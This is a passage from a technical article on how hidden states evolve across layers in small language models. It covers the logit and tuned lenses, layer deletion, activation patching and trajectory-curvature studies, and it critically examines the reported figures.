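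        print(k, repr(tok.decode([scores.argmax().item()])))
```

The blogger worked mainly with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and a passage from the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. The third example in this table comes from a test sentence where the same phrase had already appeared once, followed by "plasma".

| End of the text so far | Top word at earlier layers | Top word after the last layer | Actual next token |
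|---|---|---|---|
| "We train GPT-3, an aut" | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "oregressive" |
| "model with 175" | "million" | a comma | "billion" |
| "Other times, when people say" | other words, until the very last layers | "plasma" | "plasma" |

The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right kind, and by the middle of the model, the word it finally ranked first was usually already near the top. A path doesn't always move toward the right answer. In the second example, it went from "million", which was at least a number word, to a final comma.

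The decoded prediction after the first layer was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, although the blogger had expected the early layers to look like the input and the late ones like the output. Readers pointed out that the result depends on how one measures the difference, and a second measurement showed a smaller jump. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

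Two things help explain why the lens works. Layers add to the vector, so they tend to keep using the same coordinates. Training also penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which favors many small changes over one big one. If the penalty for a change is the square of its size, twelve changes of size 1 have a total penalty of 12, while a single change of size 12 has a penalty of 144.

### Why the logit lens fails on some models

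The lens doesn't work equally well on all small models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that on OPT-125M, the top word is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. For "Hello world", the lens would return " world" at many layers instead of a plausible continuation. They found the same problem in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and the lens gave no plausible predictions for most layers of GPT-Neo, an early open model family.

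Despite these failures, OPT-125M's earlier hidden states may already hold the information needed for its prediction, but in a form that the final norm and the word table can't read. Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. First, the later layers may add roughly the same vector for every text, and the lens leaves out this constant even though the model relies on it. Second, the coordinates drift, since nothing forces an early layer to store "the next word is dog" in the direction that the last layer uses. A few outlying coordinates make this worse, because they can be large at some layers and not at others.

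The lens can also favor certain words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged the decoded probabilities over many texts for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and compared them with the model's average output probabilities. The KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average final outputs of Pythia-160M and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

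### The tuned lens: a learned map for each layer

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems by training a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for every layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}_l = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector adds the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. In the smallest GPT-2, the two together have 590,592 parameters per layer. A separate word table would need 38.6 million per layer.

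Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ as zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. The model's parameters stay fixed, and each of 250 training steps uses about 262,000 tokens to adjust the map, reducing the KL divergence between the decoded prediction and the model's final one. The group could train the maps for a whole model in under an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards. It trained them to match the model's output rather than the actual next word, so that training would not push them to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

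The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens for all the model families tested, and much less bias. A map trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighboring layers. Maps trained on the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA transferred to Vicuna, a chat model made from it, with little loss.

A good decoder could still rely on information that the model ignores. To check this, the group searched for the directions in Pythia-410M's hidden states that most affected the tuned lens. They then replaced the states' component along each direction with its average value while the model ran. Directions that mattered more to the lens after layer 18 also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens and the model use similar features. It doesn't show that the model has already determined its prediction at a layer where the tuned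 lens gives the right word, because the learned map might combine those features earlier than the model does.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether each layer's step improves the prediction. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change to the hidden states increases the prediction error fastest. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the cosine between a layer's step and this gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time at every layer, so the steps tend to reduce the error. The cosines were never larger than 0.05 in size, but this is far above chance: only 5 percent of random vectors of the same dimension had a cosine below −0.0006. Even at 0.05, only a quarter of one percent of a step's squared length lies along the direction that would reduce the error fastest. The rest may improve the prediction only through its effect on later layers.

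### How researchers use the lenses in 2025 and 2026

Both lenses are now standard tools, and the older one, the logit lens, remains popular because it needs no training. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) applies it to GPT-2 to study how the position of relevant information affects the way a prediction develops when the model answers questions about several documents. *Tutorial 1*, a beginners' course, teaches the method on the instruction-following version of Llama-3.2-1B.

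Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, tried to use the logit lens to detect wrong predictions in GPT-2 and the 600-million-parameter Qwen3. At each layer, Rathi recorded the rank of the correct next token, then combined three features of these ranks into an uncertainty score. Given one wrong and one right prediction, the score would identify the wrong one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the model's final probability. The comparison is unfair because the score uses the rank of the correct token, which is unknown when the model generates new text. The most heavily weighted feature was the share of layers at which the correct token was among the top ten, which is close to the outcome the score is meant to predict. A fair test would use the rank of the token the model predicts.

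Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a newer variant, the Jacobian lens. It also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before decoding it, but computes that matrix from the later layers' Jacobians, the tables of sensitivities described earlier, instead of training it to match the output. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This correction may not help on GPT-2, where the plain logit lens already works fairly well.

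### Middle layers often represent a text better than the last one

Researchers also use hidden states to represent whole texts, for example to sort them by topic or find similar ones. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some middle layer beat the last one, even though the last layer has had the most processing. Choosing the best layer instead of the last improved scores by an average of 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

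The small models tested included Pythia-410M, the base version of BERT, and the 370-million-parameter Mamba, which is not a transformer. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), had found a gain of at least 2 percent in Pythia-410M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Picking the best of many layers by its score on the test tasks exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the top layer's lead is partly luck. This could plausibly explain a gain of 2 percent, but not one of 16 percent.

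Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialized in predicting the next token. This fits the logit lens results. The final layers move the vector toward the scores of particular words, and a vector that is good for choosing between "million" and a comma may not be good for recognizing that a text is about language models.

The group also proposes that middle layers compress a text, keeping what matters and discarding noise. It measures compression with an entropy:

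$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along their $i$-th main axis. Ten token vectors of equal length at right angles have an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and ten vectors pointing the same way have an entropy of 0. In Pythia and Mamba, the measures of representation quality changed markedly in the middle layers, where the group describes a "compression valley", but they changed less in BERT.

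Massive activations could also produce such a valley. In the earlier example of a first token of length 3,000 and nine others of length 100, the first token accounts for 99 percent of the squared length. The entropy is only about 0.08, even if all ten vectors are at right angles to each other. Computing the entropy with and without the first token would show how much of the valley comes from the rest of the text.

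### Deleting and swapping layers

Removing a layer shows directly how much its step matters, whereas decoding a hidden state leaves the model unchanged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed each layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by setting the layer's contribution to zero so the vector passed through unchanged. In a separate experiment, they swapped two neighboring layers. The later layers then computed their steps from the altered vector.

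When a layer was deleted or two layers were swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions without retraining. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions in every model, leaving them spread over many words. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so these layers' contributions matter more than their exact order.

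Belrose and colleagues had already found the same asymmetry in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, where deleting any single layer except the first barely increased perplexity.

Lad and colleagues attribute this robustness partly to the residual stream, which lets several layers contribute to the same prediction in parallel, so that others can make up for a missing one. The geometry of the path may explain much of the robustness even without this compensation. If a path consists of $L$ steps of equal length at right angles to one another, removing one turns the vector from start to end by an angle whose cosine is $\sqrt{(L-1)/L}$. That is about 17 degrees for the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 and 8 degrees for the 48 layers of the largest. A turn this small would often leave the top word unchanged. Real steps grow with depth, so this estimate is too high for the early layers and too low for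 the late ones.

It doesn't explain why the first layer matters so much. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding and describe it as a function of the current token alone. The layer may do much of its work on the current token, but its attention also reads earlier tokens, so the description can't be literally true. Later layers never received a bare embedding in training, so they respond badly to one.

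### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues proposed that processing goes through four stages. They based this on the deletion results and other measurements on 16 models, including the smallest GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-1B.

| Stage | Rough position | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | join pieces of words and names into units | attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and the model can't do without the first layer |
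| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | build features of meaning from the context | probes for word meaning improve, but decoded predictions stay uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turn features into likely next words | decoded predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | remove unlikely words | feed-forward outputs grow, and neurons that lower word scores multiply |

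A neuron is one of the numbers in the widened vector inside the feed-forward step. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state, and multiplying that vector by the word table shows which words' scores it raises or lowers. Lad and colleagues call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the scores of a few words, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. In the models they studied, prediction neurons appeared around the middle layers and became more common with depth, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers.

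To test the last stage, the researchers ran some blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain than the original's. Models with repeated layers at 80 to 90 percent of their depth also did better on standard tests. This supports the idea that late layers sharpen a prediction that already exists.

The evidence for the boundary between feature engineering and prediction is weaker. It comes largely from the plain logit lens, which shows uncertain predictions in the first half of the models. But the tuned lens gets better predictions from early layers, so some of the apparent uncertainty is due to the logit lens itself. Using a tuned lens would probably move the start of the prediction stage earlier, at least in some models.

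The stages are also averages over a million tokens. Lad and colleagues accept that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The "plasma" example, where the right word appeared only in the last layers, shows how much these paths can differ.

### Moving a state somewhere else

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured the path of the last token through Llama 3.1 8B at 64 points, using 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Step length stayed roughly constant in the early layers and rose later, most steeply in the last third of the model. The direction of the hidden state changed less with depth, as the cosine between neighboring points rose. Longer steps can change the direction less because the hidden state also grows.

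Feed-forward steps were consistently longer than attention steps and changed the hidden-state vector's direction more. Attention can still matter as much for the next word, since a short step can carry information from earlier tokens.

The researchers then tested whether a displaced path returns to its usual course. They laid a grid of points, typically 10 by 10, over the plane spanned by the two main axes of all the recorded states. While the model processed "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", they replaced its hidden state with one of the grid points, a procedure they call teleporting. They repeated this at several depths and followed the state for the next 12 points, or six layers.

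| Where they moved the state | What happened |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | paths varied widely and often ended far from the usual course |
| Layers 7, 15 and 23 | paths recovered better, with less spread |
| Layer 31 | the most drastic departures |

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model may correct its own errors, with the usual path acting as a kind of attractor, to which nearby paths return. The result at layer 31 is weak evidence either way, since hardly any layers remain to bring the state back. Layer 0 is a stronger exception, consistent with the deletion experiments, in which disturbing the first layer did the most harm.

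The researchers doubt that such large moves are realistic. They write that teleporting may not capture how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping states between texts instead. The replacement also keeps only the two chosen coordinates. It sets the other 4,094 to their averages over all texts and depths, so the new state contains almost nothing about the sentence. A state could therefore return to the usual region of a two-dimensional plot and still produce a completely different next word. Since even gibberish stays close to the common path, a state could also rejoin that path without recovering what was specific to its text.

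### Does the model use what a state contains?

Activation patching is the more realistic swap that Fernando and Guitchounts had in mind, and it distinguishes a state that merely carries information from one that the model uses. For example, we run GPT-2 on "The capital of Italy is" and save its states. We then run it on "The capital of France is" and replace a single state, such as that of " France" after layer 6, with the state at the same position in the Italian run. The remaining layers run as usual. If the prediction moves from "Paris" toward "Rome", the model uses something in that state. If it doesn't move, a probe might still find the country there, but the patch gives no evidence that the answer depends on it. We can express the effect as a percentage. If "Rome" scores 4 points below "Paris" in the unpatched French run, 4 above it in the Italian run and 2 above it after the patch,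 the patch has transferred 6 of the 8 points, or 75 percent.

Patching at either end of the path gives trivial results. Patching the embedding of " France" is the same as changing the prompt, and patching the last token's state after layer 12 always transfers the whole prediction, because the model computes the next word from that state alone. Patching " France" after layer 12 has no effect, since no later layer uses it. Patching at the layers in between shows at what depth the country's influence passes from one token to another.

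Researchers now make such interventions on small models and on particular kinds of token. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses causal analysis by layer and attention head to study how the smallest GPT-2 handles negated sentences. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests whether punctuation tokens are necessary and sufficient for a model's performance. Researchers test whether a state is necessary by replacing it with an uninformative one, and whether it is sufficient by inserting it into a run on another text to see if the answer changes. A state can fail the necessity test and still matter, because the same information may reach the last token by another route.

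## Does the shape of a path depend on the text?

The text affects where a hidden-state path runs, although even gibberish produces a path close to the usual one. It is less clear whether the text also affects the path's shape, meaning its length and how sharply it turns. If hard problems bent the path more than simple phrases did, researchers could recognize a hard prompt from its hidden states without training a probe.

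In June 2026, Pandey and colleagues reported this effect in three small models: GPT-2, TinyLlama and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The other evidence from small models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, concerns emotional wording. Research on sentence endings and wrong answers used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B.

### Five kinds of prompt in three small models

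Pandey and colleagues wrote five kinds of prompts, 30 of each. The table shows the average turning angles in radians. Each path follows the hidden state averaged over a prompt's tokens or, for single words, the last token's hidden state.

| Kind of prompt | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rewordings | "cat", "a cat", "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Single words from a category | "eagle", "ferry", "grief" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
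| Ambiguous words in sentences | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The paths turned by an average of 41 to 48 degrees for reasoning prompts and 15 to 18 degrees for rewordings. Apart from the ambiguous words, the kinds of prompt ranked in the same order by path length as by curvature. The sharpest turns came in layers 2 to 5 of GPT-2, 5 to 10 of TinyLlama and 5 to 9 of Qwen2.5. The group concluded that curvature may indicate how much computation a task needs.

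Each of the 15 pairs of ambiguous prompts used the same word in two sentences. One sentence from the pair in the table is "I deposited money at the bank." In GPT-2, the distance between the two rescaled states grew from 0.11 at the embedding to 0.67 at the last layer. The group reported this as a 5.6-fold increase, compared with 4.9-fold in TinyLlama and 5.1-fold in Qwen2.5. The separation began at 20 to 25 percent of the depth in all three models. For unambiguous words in similar sentences, the distance hardly grew.

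The group also tested whether prompts from the same category move closer together. They scaled each state to length 1 and computed a convergence index:

$$\mathrm{CI}(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between prompts in one category, such as animals, and $D_{\text{between}}$ is their average distance from prompts outside it. If animal prompts were on average 0.5 apart and 0.9 from other prompts, the index would be 0.4. The index peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5, between 75 and 86 percent of the way through the layers. When categories were randomly reassigned, it was at most 0.03.

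A fourth finding concerned depth more than text. The cosine between neighboring hidden states was low in the first quarter of each model, higher in the middle half and slightly lower in the last quarter. Pandey and colleagues describe these as three universal phases with consistent boundaries, but they defined the boundaries as one quarter and three quarters of the depth, so the agreement between models on where the boundaries fall isn't evidence that they are consistent.

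Of the four controls, only the random categories and an untrained copy of each model test these findings. In the untrained copies, the turning angles for different kinds of prompt differed by less than 0.05 radians. The third control shuffles the layers, which destroys any gradual trend, whatever its cause. The fourth redraws the charts with other dimensionality-reduction methods, which can't change the measures because they use the full vectors.

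### Problems with the reported figures

The caption for the chart of ambiguous words gives a starting distance of 0.103 and a final distance of 0.666, and describes their ratio as 6.5 "in mock data". The main text presents nearly the same distances, 0.11 and 0.67, as measurements from GPT-2. Pandey and colleagues don't explain "mock data", so readers can't tell which of these figures came from running a model.

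The ratio of 5.6 in the text also appears to be wrong. Dividing 0.67 by 0.11 gives 6.1, and rounding can't account for the difference. Averaging the 15 separate ratios might, but the group doesn't mention doing that. The text also says that the distance in GPT-2 rises from about layer 5, or 42 percent of the depth, while a summary table puts the start at 22 percent.

The starting distances are harder to explain. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 use rotary position embeddings, so "bank" begins with the same vector in every sentence. The starting distance between its two states must therefore be zero, which makes the ratio of final to starting distance undefined. If the group instead averaged all the tokens in each sentence, the other words would create most of the starting distance, and its growth would describe the sentences more than the word "bank". The chart also shows a flat distance of about 0.09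 for unambiguous words, which is odd because attention should separate their paths too when the earlier words differ.

The effect sizes don't fit the averages either. They are given as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, calculated on the ranks of the angles. Two groups of 30 that don't overlap at all would give a $d$ of about 3.4. In GPT-2, the reasoning prompts averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the rewordings averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Unless the values had a very unusual distribution, these groups would hardly overlap and $d$ would be close to 3.4, but the reported value is 2.31.

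The angles are surprisingly small, given that the measurements described earlier suggest that steps are nearly perpendicular. A path of 12 equal steps that turned 18 degrees at each layer, in unrelated directions, would have a line-shape score of about 1.1. Turns of 45 degrees would give about 1.6, still far below the random-walk value of 3.5.

Averaging over tokens explains some of this difference. Suppose each token's step has a part of length 1 that is the same for all tokens and layers, and a part of length 3 that is unrelated across tokens and layers. A single token's path would then turn by 84 degrees at each layer. Averaging cancels much of the unrelated part, so the average path would turn by 69 degrees for five tokens and 58 degrees for ten. Both angles are still far from 18 degrees, and the angle would be larger still for a phrase as short as "a small cat".

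The group used the library's saved states, whose last entry comes after the final norm, so the last step can point almost opposite to the one before it. This should have made the angles larger. A single turn of 150 degrees would add 0.24 radians to an average over GPT-2's 11 angles. The other ten angles would then have to average less than 5 degrees to give the average reported for the rewordings.

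### Prompt length and other differences

Even if the figures are right, they don't establish that reasoning bends the path. The reasoning prompts are longer than the rewordings, contain several sentences and include periods. Pandey and colleagues give a range of 5 to 15 tokens for the prompts, but "cat" is shorter. The untrained models rule out an effect of length that comes from the architecture alone, although a trained model could still respond to length or punctuation, whatever the text means.

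The averaging example suggests that longer prompts should have straighter paths, which is the opposite of the reported pattern. Length could act in other ways, for example through the first token, whose very large values affect a short average differently from a long one, so researchers would have to measure the effect. Gjølbye and colleagues did this for paths across generated words, both by correcting for length statistically and by comparing texts of similar length.

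The single-word results are also evidence against the idea that curvature measures difficulty. "Grief" hardly requires more reasoning than "a small cat", but in GPT-2 the paths for single words turned by 0.20 radians more than those for the rewordings. The paths for reasoning prompts turned by only 0.27 radians more than those for single words. The significance tests also treat the 30 rewordings as independent, but if every noun had five versions, as "cat" does in the published examples, the rewordings would cover only six nouns.

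The convergence index may have a separate problem in GPT-2, which has massive activations at the first token. If these make up most of the vector's length, the vectors for all one-token prompts will point in nearly the same direction after rescaling. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces end in an ordinary token, so their vectors would point elsewhere, and the prompts could group by number of tokens instead of meaning. Using only words with the same number of tokens would remove this problem.

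The method and two general claims are still useful. Because of attention, a word's path must depend on its context. It is also plausible that texts with related meanings move closer together within a model, since Skean and colleagues found that middle layers usually do better than the last one at grouping texts. The claim that reasoning prompts bend the path more has no comparable support, and the exact angles and ratios are too uncertain to rely on until someone reproduces them. Pandey and colleagues published their code, and the GPT-2 part takes about 45 minutes to run with less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. They call all four findings observational and name activation patching as the next step.

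### Changing the emotional tone of a sentence

Comparing sentences that differ by only a word or two avoids most of the length problem. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, did this with 20 sets of prompts in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each set had a neutral sentence and moderately positive, strongly positive, moderately negative and strongly negative versions of it. One neutral sentence was "Before presenting your findings, practice your delivery repeatedly." The other versions replaced the last word with "eagerly", "passionately", "nervously" or "desperately". The sets also covered moral, logical and other themes, and Manson calls whatever the changed words add "concern".

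Manson multiplied each vector by the model's word table before measuring it, so a movement counted only to the extent that it changed word scores. The curvature formula was

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 \lVert a \rVert^2 - (v \cdot a)^2}}{\lVert v \rVert^3}$$

where $v$ is the average movement around a layer and $a$ is the change in movement. This is one divided by the radius of the curve, so a straight path scores 0.

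The average curvature hardly changed. In Llama it was 0.0743 for the neutral sentences and between 0.0745 and 0.0750 for the others, an increase of 0.2 to 0.9 percent. In Gemma the changes ranged from a 1.6 percent fall to a 1.3 percent rise. Manson found larger differences by comparing the sentences token by token and layer by layer, ignoring whether the curvature rose or fell. In Llama, the average difference from the neutral sentence was 0.0063 for moderately positive wording and 0.0085 for strongly positive wording, or 8 and 11 percent of the average curvature.

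Manson concludes that stronger concern bends Llama's paths more. The data support this only for positive wording, where both curvature (p = 0.006) and step length (p = 0.016) increased. For negative wording, the p-values were 0.27 and 0.34, and none of the increases in Gemma was significant. Because there were eight tests, the step-length result would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple testing.

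Absolute differences can't be negative, so replacing any word would produce some difference. Manson lists the lack of comparisons with neutral synonyms, scrambled sentences and untrained weights among the study's limitations. Without these comparisons, the results can't separate the effect of emotional tone from the effect of using a different word.

The formula also explains some patterns that Manson attributes to the models. Like Menger curvature, it halves when every vector doubles, so paths with longer steps tend to have lower curvature even if they turn through the same angles. In Llama, step length and curvature had a correlation of −0.89, which Manson tentatively interprets as a budget that the model divides between moving and turning. Scale is a simpler explanation. It also makes the comparison between models doubtful, because Gemma's curvature was about 2,000 times smaller than Llama's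 but its steps were much longer.

### Straighter paths at the ends of sentences

In November 2026, He and colleagues compared words within the same stories. They ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the Natural Stories texts, for which other researchers had recorded how long people take to read each word. They measured the turning and the straightness ratio of each word's path across layers.

Both measures fell at the last word of a sentence and rose again afterward, so the paths were straighter at sentence endings. The path from word to word also straightened there. People read the last word more slowly than the words around it. Surprisal, which is higher for words the model assigned a lower probability, instead peaked at the first word of the next sentence.

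The group then tested whether ordinary differences in processing difficulty could explain the change. They gave each word three scores:

- the number of grammatical relations still open after it
- the distance spanned by the relations that it completes
- how much its meaning differs from that of the previous four words

Human behavior gives these scores some support. In an earlier experiment, 50 listeners marked where they heard boundaries in recorded speech, with 5,140 possible positions. He and colleagues found that the odds of a mark fell by 31 percent for each standard-deviation increase in open relations, and rose by 9 percent for the distance and 16 percent for the difference in meaning, after accounting for grammar and intonation.

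For Qwen3, both path measures could be predicted substantially better from the three scores plus whether a word ended its sentence than from the scores alone. The prediction of surprisal improved much less. The shape of a path can therefore change at the end of a sentence without a matching change in how well the model predicts the next word.

Punctuation may be the cause. He and colleagues averaged all the tokens in a word and counted a period as part of the word before it, so the last word of a sentence is usually an average of at least two tokens, while most other words have no punctuation. In the averaging example above, averaging two tokens instead of one reduces the turn from 84 to 80 degrees with no change in meaning. Periods also have massive activations in some models. Measuring the word's own tokens without the period, or comparing sentence endings with words before a comma, would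 show how much of the effect remains. The group tested only one model, on English stories.

### Do correct answers have a characteristic shape?

Pandey and colleagues suggested that curvature could one day flag difficult inputs. Damirchi and colleagues had already tried a related, more practical test in March 2026, using the path's shape to tell correct answers from wrong ones in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

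They attached each possible answer to its question, ran the text through the model and computed the measures described earlier, including speed, acceleration, curvature and path length. They knew the correct answers when they looked for a rule for each measure, so the results are optimistic. Speed did best, and it beat Llama's accuracy on some of the four question sets. But no measure consistently matched Llama's accuracy on all four, and the results for Qwen2.5 were even less consistent.

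Measures such as speed and curvature discard the direction of each step. To use the directions too, Damirchi and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It had 4.8 million parameters and read every step of every token. They trained it on one question set, tested it on eight others, and repeated this for eight training sets in total. On average, it beat a linear probe on the middle layer by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the training set.

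The researchers then varied the classifier's input. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B on question sets that weren't in the training data.

| What the classifier read | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| All steps, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
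| All steps, ignoring order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Steps of the last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | not reported |
| All hidden states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

The order of the steps matters, since the classifier that ignored it did worse in all three cases. The fourth row is closest to what most studies mean by a path across depth. One token's path did almost as well as the paths of all tokens together when the training set was ARC-Easy, but clearly worse when it was ARC-Challenge. In the last row, hidden states did better than steps in one case, about as well in another and worse in the third, which weakens the case for using steps instead of states.

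One unusual result raises the ARC-Challenge average. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge's science questions scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ scored 85.1 percent. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge LSTM's lead over the probe falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

The LSTM takes thousands of coordinates as input at every step, and Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features it learned remain implicit. Its success therefore doesn't mean that correct answers have straighter or shorter paths.

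### Where along the path wrong answers stand out

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) tested the same LSTM classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The classifier had to score the correct answer above every wrong one. The table averages the results over three training sets and eight sets of reasoning questions.

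| Classifier | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 63.7% | 68.8% | 74.1% |
| LSTM on the steps | 66.4% | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| LSTM plus information about the states | 74.7% | 82.3% | 82.2% |

The steps beat the probe by 2.7 points in Llama, did about as well in Qwen2.5 and did worse in Qwen3. Even in Llama, after training on ARC-Challenge, the steps scored 63.2 percent on unseen sets and the probe 64.1, whereas Damirchi and colleagues had found a lead of almost nine points for the steps. The August study used partly different test sets and tested every layer to choose the one for the probe, which probably explains some of the difference.

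The researchers argue that steps alone leave out where a movement started, and that the same step can mean different things in different places. They therefore gave the classifier two more inputs taken from the answer's tokens. One is a rough location, given by which of 128 learned regions contains the final state. The other is the direction of the states at six layers, without their length. These additions have only 0.3 million parameters and raised accuracy on unseen reasoning sets by 7 to 12 points in Llama, depending on the training set.

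Step length, the simplest aspect of shape, improved the LSTM's accuracy in only one of two tests. Scaling every step to length 1 lowered accuracy on four reasoning sets from 64.9 to 53.7 percent when the LSTM was trained on ARC-Challenge, but accuracy stayed at about 72 percent when the LSTM was trained on ARC-Easy.

They retrained the full classifier with the two extra inputs taken from different parts of Llama's 32 layers to find where along the path the difference is easiest to detect.

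| Layers used for the extra inputs | Reasoning questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (steps only) | 63.1% | not reported for this run |
| First third (0–10) | 63.7% | 52.5% |
| Middle third (11–21) | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| Last third (22–31) | 69.5% | 57.3% |
| All 32 | 74.0% | 63.7% |

For reasoning questions, the first third of the model added almost nothing, while six layers from the middle third did better than all 32. The linear probe also worked best in the middle, between layers 13 and 16. A classifier can best detect a wrong answer in these layers, but the model may make the mistake elsewhere. The classifier also judged answers that the researchers supplied, not reasoning that the model had written itself. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues followed reasoning that models wrote and found that correct and incorrect solutions diverge late, meaning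 in the later steps of the written solution, not in later layers.

Answer length can mislead this kind of study too. The August researchers tested a rule that always picks the shortest answer, without using a language model. It was right 88.8 percent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.9 percent on HaluEval, two common question sets. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They dropped both sets and kept only those on which the rule did worse than chance.

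Nobody has run these tests on GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. The method may work less well on them, because a classifier can only detect differences that are present in the model's states. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, the results varied a lot with the subject of the text. Given a correct and an incorrect completion, a linear classifier on the states after layer 14 ranked the correct one higher 92 percent of the time on one set of factual texts and 61 percent on another. Guessing would give 50 percent.

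## Can stages of processing be decoded from the recorded states?

Lad and colleagues based their four stages partly on what happened when they deleted layers. Another approach is to name the stages in advance, label the recorded hidden states by stage and train a classifier to predict the labels. The July 2026 forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* reported that this works in seven small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Phi-1.5, TinyLlama, OPT-125M, GPT-2, DistilGPT2 and the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

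The classifiers probably recover the labels, but the labels may reflect something much simpler than a stage of processing, such as a token's position in the text or the model's confidence.

### The seven-model study

This is a forum report by one person without a research affiliation, who offered to share the code if enough people were interested. Jean-Denis Bosange Batuli, who runs a company called IDChain, signed an earlier post from the same project, *Geometric Dynamics of LLMs*.

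The author recorded hidden states at every layer while the models generated text, and sorted them into "syntax-like", "decision-like" and "stabilizing" states. The author calls these "proxy states" because they are measurable stand-ins for functions that nobody can observe directly. The author says that classifiers decoded several categories with high accuracy, and that the patterns stayed fairly stable across different kinds of prompt but appeared at different layers in different models. The post doesn't include accuracy figures, the number of prompts or the rule for assigning the labels.

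The author also says the models cluster by their internal dynamics, not simply by size. That fits poorly with the author's earlier audit of 17 models, described in *Stop Looking at Perplexity. The Real Story is in the Geometry*. In 1,224 runs, model identity explained only 7 percent of the variation in a measure of instability, while prompt type explained 17 percent. Most of the apparent model families disappeared, and six hypotheses from smaller panels turned out to be wrong. The July study used different measures, so the audit doesn't directly contradict it, but it gives reason to expect that clusters of seven models may not hold up.

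### What a linear probe measures

The classifiers were linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state $x$ by a trained weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

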